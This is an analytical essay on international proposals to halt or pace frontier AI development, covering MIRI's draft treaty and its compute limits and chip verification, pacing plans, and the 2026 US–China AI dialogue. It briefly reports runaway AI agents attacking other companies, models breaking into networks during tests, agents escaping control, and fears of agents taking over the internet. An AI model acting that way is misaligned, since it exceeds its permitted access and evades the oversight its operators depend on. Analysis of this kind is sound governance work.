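The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Public campaigns for a ban have been much less specific. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

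Scher and colleagues think the United States and China would both have to take part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two countries would therefore lead a coalition open to everyone. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

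The limits apply to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training for a model that already exists | Banned |

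These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train successors on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a rough substitute and leave a wide margin. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

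### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would search for undeclared chips by checking sales records and electricity use, making reporting compulsory, and interviewing people who build data centres. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

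Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because few companies make the best chips or the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so this limit would let a data centre serve customers but not train a new system. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Chips that monitor themselves would make verification less intrusive, but secure versions are probably two to five years away.

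Finding sites that a government wants to hide is the difficult part of verification. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The table applies their rate, which is fairly optimistic, to larger sites. It also includes 10^26 operations, the level at which the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled unpublished models.

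| H100-equivalents at the site | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. If it were as efficient as OpenAI's data centres, it would need only about 1.1 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what Huawei's site at Horinger appears to use. But to build a superintelligence quickly with present algorithms, a government would need at least 10,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size.

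Inspectors would have less success checking whether a country had declared all its chips. Epoch's highest and lowest estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 130 sites with 10,000 chips each. The total is too uncertain for inspectors to rule out a few missing sites by comparing it with China's declaration, so they would have to find the buildings.

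### Better algorithms and stolen models

A halt that restricted only chips would become less effective every year. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by about two thirds a year. Sometimes a single idea cuts it by much more, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it reduced it by a factor of about seven. If the usual trend continued for four years, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could train in two weeks a model that would take it more than three years to train today.

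Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into more efficient training, more powerful AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This might reveal a large secret programme, but a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

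AI systems that can do research make the problem worse. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is no longer a safe assumption, because METR believes AI's help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The draft would let companies keep running the models they already have, and interviews with human researchers would reveal less if AI did most of the research.

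Inspectors would then have to check what those models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that this is much harder than detecting the training of a new model and could become impossible as AI improves. Scher also acknowledges in a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. The halt designed in 2025 would probably need much more intrusive rules if governments adopted it now.

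Verification could also miss stolen models. A copy of a model's weights uses no power until somebody runs it, so satellites and chip counts cannot show that a government doesn't have one. A halt would make theft more valuable, because a stolen model would no longer be out of date within months. The thief could improve the model in secret. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed without monitoring, could reach the draft's limit for further training in 73 days.

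The best defence is to prevent the theft of model weights. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to agree on security standards for weights and test those standards in a government facility. That would protect American models, but it could not reassure China that the United States had not stolen a Chinese model.

### What happens to countries that refuse or cheat

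Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them, and might face sanctions. Most would have a strong incentive to join, since few can make such chips themselves.

It is much less clear how the agreement would control the United States and China. Either could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, and the suspected country would have to accept the inspectors. Each country could therefore block inspections of its own sites, as well as a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and refusing an inspection would look bad, but a refusal would not prove that the country was cheating.

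If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", such as hacking an AI project, seizing its chips, or destroying them by military force. Any member could act alone if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and the Council would review the action. Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to the agreement. Concentrating the chips in declared sites would make them easier to watch and easier to destroy.

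The draft therefore relies on much the same threat as MAIM, but it fixes some of MAIM's weaknesses. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, had criticised MAIM for drawing its red line too late. The draft draws one much earlier, at large training runs and undeclared chips. Both countries would know the rules in advance, and inspectors would already be at the known sites, so a false alarm over an ordinary data centre would be less likely.

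But an attack on American or Chinese data centres would still be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. The draft tries to reduce this danger by having members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action. A government would have to keep this promise just after its rival had accused it of breaking the treaty and bombed its data centres. If it had broken the treaty, there would be little reason to trust it to keep this promise.

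The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are of limited use for judging whether nuclear-armed states can be deterred. They include Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, none of which involved a target with nuclear weapons. Threats of force are most believable against countries without nuclear weapons, but those countries are unlikely to build a superintelligence first.

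Withdrawal presents a similar problem. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A nuclear-armed country that wanted to resume the race would have a strong reason to refuse. The draft cites the sanctions on North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to support the principle that a state remains subject to pressure after it leaves a treaty, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

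A country that openly broke the agreement could also move quickly, because its data centres would still exist. At the rate in the table, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the world's chips and chip factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips would leave the United States with about seven times China's compute, so China would have more to fear if the agreement collapsed.

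### Pacing instead of halting

Support for a slowdown grew quickly in the summer of 2026, including among people who build frontier AI. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged the report arguably more important than the company's headline-making dispute with the US government over access to its models.

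In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that society might need to "buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the heads of American AI companies coming to a similar view.

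The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped the letter attract signatures, but it does not specify what pace would be too fast or who would decide.

IFP tested the letter's claims and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research. For example, the length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. IFP found less evidence about how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous the result will be. It also judged "pacing" too vague to guide policy.

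Under IFP's conditional alternative, governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, governments would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses for existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Companies would find this plan easier to accept than a halt, but it might do little to calm a rival that fears rapid American progress.

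In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to advance "drastically faster" by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked other companies that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

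The plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

This was a change of mind for Amodei, who in January had thought a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral steps modest, which seems fair, since an evaluator in the office doesn't by itself delay any model. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects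 a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

| Proposal | What governments would do now | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Start with transparency and measures to build confidence | The full halt, once leaders want it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Support international work on tools for slowing AI | Whether to slow down, when and by how much |
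| IFP | Pay for research on verification, watch automated research more closely, tighten chip controls, and discuss guidelines with China | The exact thresholds, and whether to enforce them |
| Amodei, September | Require embedded evaluators at frontier companies | Limits on speed, first among democracies and then with China |

Pacing would require much less of companies and governments than a halt, but rivals would find it harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing a halt could look for large training runs and slow the connections between chips. To enforce a limit on automated research, they would have to know what finished models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be hardest to monitor. From outside, thousands of AI agents working on a better algorithm might look much like thousands writing software for customers.

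Embedded evaluators could tell the difference by reading the agents' work and talking to staff. This may be enough within the United States. A deal with China would require each government to trust evaluators at the other country's companies. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept an American evaluator's word about evidence it cannot see, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and the American government is just as unlikely to accept a Chinese evaluator's.

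### Would China keep an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, that China would cheat on a treaty. In their view, American companies would comply because courts would enforce the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. They compare such cheating to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They add that China is behind, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

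They also think verification is "almost impossible". The same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and nothing an inspector could count would differ between the two uses.

This last objection is much stronger against rules on how countries use AI than against limits on training. An inspector can see that somebody is training a model on 100,000 chips without knowing what the model will be used for. But the objection does apply to pacing, because automated research is a use of a finished model.

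Another reply is that inspections have never required trust. The blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and suggests that countries could declare their largest data centres as they now declare nuclear sites. Inspections can be intrusive, and the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of visits in its first few years. Even so, four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it could not survive one superintelligence. The nuclear record is good evidence that rivals will accept inspectors, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch every violator.

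Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, machines and expertise, and develop American AI as fast as possible. But some of their best evidence against a treaty also counts against this plan. They describe fraud involving servers in Singapore and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services, both ways around the export controls they want to strengthen. They believe better enforcement would help, and it might. Inspectors inside China would also help, but sending them would require an agreement.

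A slowdown could favour either the United States or China, depending partly on the quality of the inspections. If both countries obeyed a halt, the United States would keep its lead in models and chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If China cheated successfully, it would catch up, so each government has reason to fear a different result.

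Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", and to give it up in exchange for a deal that limits how fast both countries develop AI. If throttling meant tighter chip controls, the threat would be far safer than one to bomb data centres. But China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

Amodei and IFP want to talk to China while keeping or tightening the controls on chips. That would preserve American bargaining power, but it offers China little in return for slowing down. The MIRI draft would offer China more, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors could track the chips. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent.

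The United States could also start by slowing its own AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. This is plausible, given how much Chinese developers seem to learn by copying. But it wouldn't stop a company that could make progress without American help, and a long slowdown would give China time to catch up.

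How much risk of undetected cheating to accept in an agreement depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small lead in one kind of model might not bring military dominance, especially if the United States kept its nuclear weapons and industrial strength. If so, an agreement that failed to prevent some cheating could still be better than a race. But if a lead of a few months could be decisive, almost no inspection system would be good enough.

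Governments may have to choose before better verification methods are ready. American voters seem open to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But *The Scramble*, a post on an effective altruism forum, predicts that any deal with China will come from a rushed response to a crisis, without years of preparation by a technical agency. Inspectors would then have to rely on methods that already existed. IFP wants the government and industry to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre now. Without them, the only reliable way to be sure about a suspicious data centre in a crisis might be to switch it off.

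## The US–China talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They are not negotiating a halt or slowdown in AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the State and Commerce departments among the American participants, and the foreign ministry and internet regulator among the Chinese. The meeting led later that year to an agreement on the importance of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*, an article in the newsletter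 AI Safety in China. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House did not formally announce the dialogue at first. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important results of the trip.

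Outside experts did not expect much. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI that would leave out export controls. It also recommended that each country send technical experts along with senior officials, because the Geneva meeting had stalled.

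The governments assigned the AI talks to their trade negotiators. On 20 September, China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

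One advantage of this arrangement is that trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also ties AI safety to tariffs, so the AI talks might well stop if the trade truce collapsed.

In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to 何, Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and cited AI agents that escape control as an example of the risks to discuss.

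### What the two governments announced in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its announcement as a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
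|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Says both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Uses only "AI" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so its name for the talks does not mean they are about systems far more capable than humans. The White House says China accepted the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use it. Triolo had hoped for a shared definition of a frontier model, but the two governments used different terms for AI.

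The announcements otherwise match, partly because they contain so little. Neither mentions limits on training, inspections, or a level of capability that would worry either government. The fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement in a one-page statement with few details.

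### Regulation and human control

According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add other guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

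Their positions had changed little by November. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

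The most specific claim came on 20 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

China has not confirmed Bessent's account. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent's description also varied, covering "any military decisions" at one point and only major ones at another. That is a large difference for armed forces that use automatic missile defences. Until the governments publish a text, the claim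 rests on one official's account of a conversation.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI subject to human judgment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

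Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue, and no English-language news report appears to describe one or say that the channel is working. Bessent was in Shenzhen, so officials may have discussed AI without announcing it, or announced it only in Chinese.

But governments usually publicise such meetings. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that on the day of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had discussed tariffs by video on 13 November. The ministry would probably have announced an AI session too. Most likely, the exchange is late or the leaders' own conversation took its place. Neither government has published any result on model testing.

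### The false report about a Chinese ship

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a September article for The Intercept, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) described an incident that seems well suited to such talks. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

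The article's evidence does not fully support its headline. Biddle takes the facts from a CNN report of 18 September, so the two articles count as one source. Neither government appears to have published its own account. The forces prepared to board a ship but did not board it. Boarding it could have led to shooting, but a fight over one ship would have been several steps short of nuclear war.

There is no evidence that the incident influenced the talks, and neither government's announcement on AI mentions it. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, and Reuters reported the plan for September talks in July, two months before the public heard about the ship. However, officials may have known about the incident much earlier, and CNN's report appeared two days before the New York meeting.

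The incident is still a useful test of what the two countries have agreed. The rule Bessent described would have changed nothing, because people were involved throughout. A human analyst asked for the report and human commanders prepared the operation, but they believed something false.

An AI incident channel might not have helped either, because nobody would have thought to use it until they knew the AI had made a mistake. The planned military crisis line looks more useful, because American officers could have used it to ask about the cargo. But they might not have believed the answer, and if the report had been true, asking would have warned the ship.

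### What an incident channel can do

A channel is most useful when one country knows that something has gone wrong and the other might take it for an attack. This could easily happen, since Biddle notes that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' networks during tests. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might suspect American intelligence. A quick message could explain the accident, help Chinese engineers find the agents, and give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating.

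A government carrying out a real attack might also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think a break-in is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 30% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower the chance that the break-in was deliberate from 50% to 25%, while the absence of one would raise it to about 88%.

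Once both sides rely on a channel to report accidents, silence becomes more alarming. But a government can only report accidents it knows about. If Washington learned of an accident as late as the public learned about OpenAI's runaway agents, Beijing might spend two months believing that the United States had attacked it. The channel would work much better if both countries legally required companies to report serious incidents to their governments within hours.

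The US–China channel would not slow AI development even if it worked perfectly. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue that covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline gave the leaders a quick way to talk in a crisis, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

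An accident alert system would also do little to reduce the fear behind preventive attack. China could receive a truthful warning about every American accident and still worry that an American project was about to succeed. The commitment problem arises from successful projects, which the system would not cover.

### Have the two governments accepted a race?

American officials say openly that they want to win the AI race. Berkowitz writes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. Bessent, who runs the talks with China, said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met.

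Washington prefers voluntary measures at home as well. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures could make American AI safer, but they don't limit how fast the companies develop it, and they give China no way to check compliance.

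China talks much more than the United States about governing AI internationally. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). This could be a sincere effort to manage the risks, but it also wins China friends and customers. Poorer countries' governments often want access to AI more than limits on it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations for an international meeting that summer, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

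Xi's requests are also modest. In the Chinese summaries, he asks for communication, coordination and human control, but not for the United States to limit its most capable models. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They also correctly expected more chip restrictions whatever happened.

Neither government is publicly trying to stop the race, and neither has proposed a limit of any kind. Both seem willing to compete while trying to avoid accidents. Calling this a "managed race" overstates how much they manage it, since they have held only one confirmed session on AI, during trade talks, and have a channel with no announced staff or rules.

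The talks are only moderate evidence of what the two countries would do if one of them came close to superintelligence, because Chinese leaders may be calm only as long as they don't expect it soon. But a government that thought its rival was months away from being able to disarm it would probably ask for more than a hotline. Xi's behaviour suggests that Chinese leaders did not think the United States was that close in November 2026.

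Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They may not spend long on AI, because their trade truce expires on 10 January.
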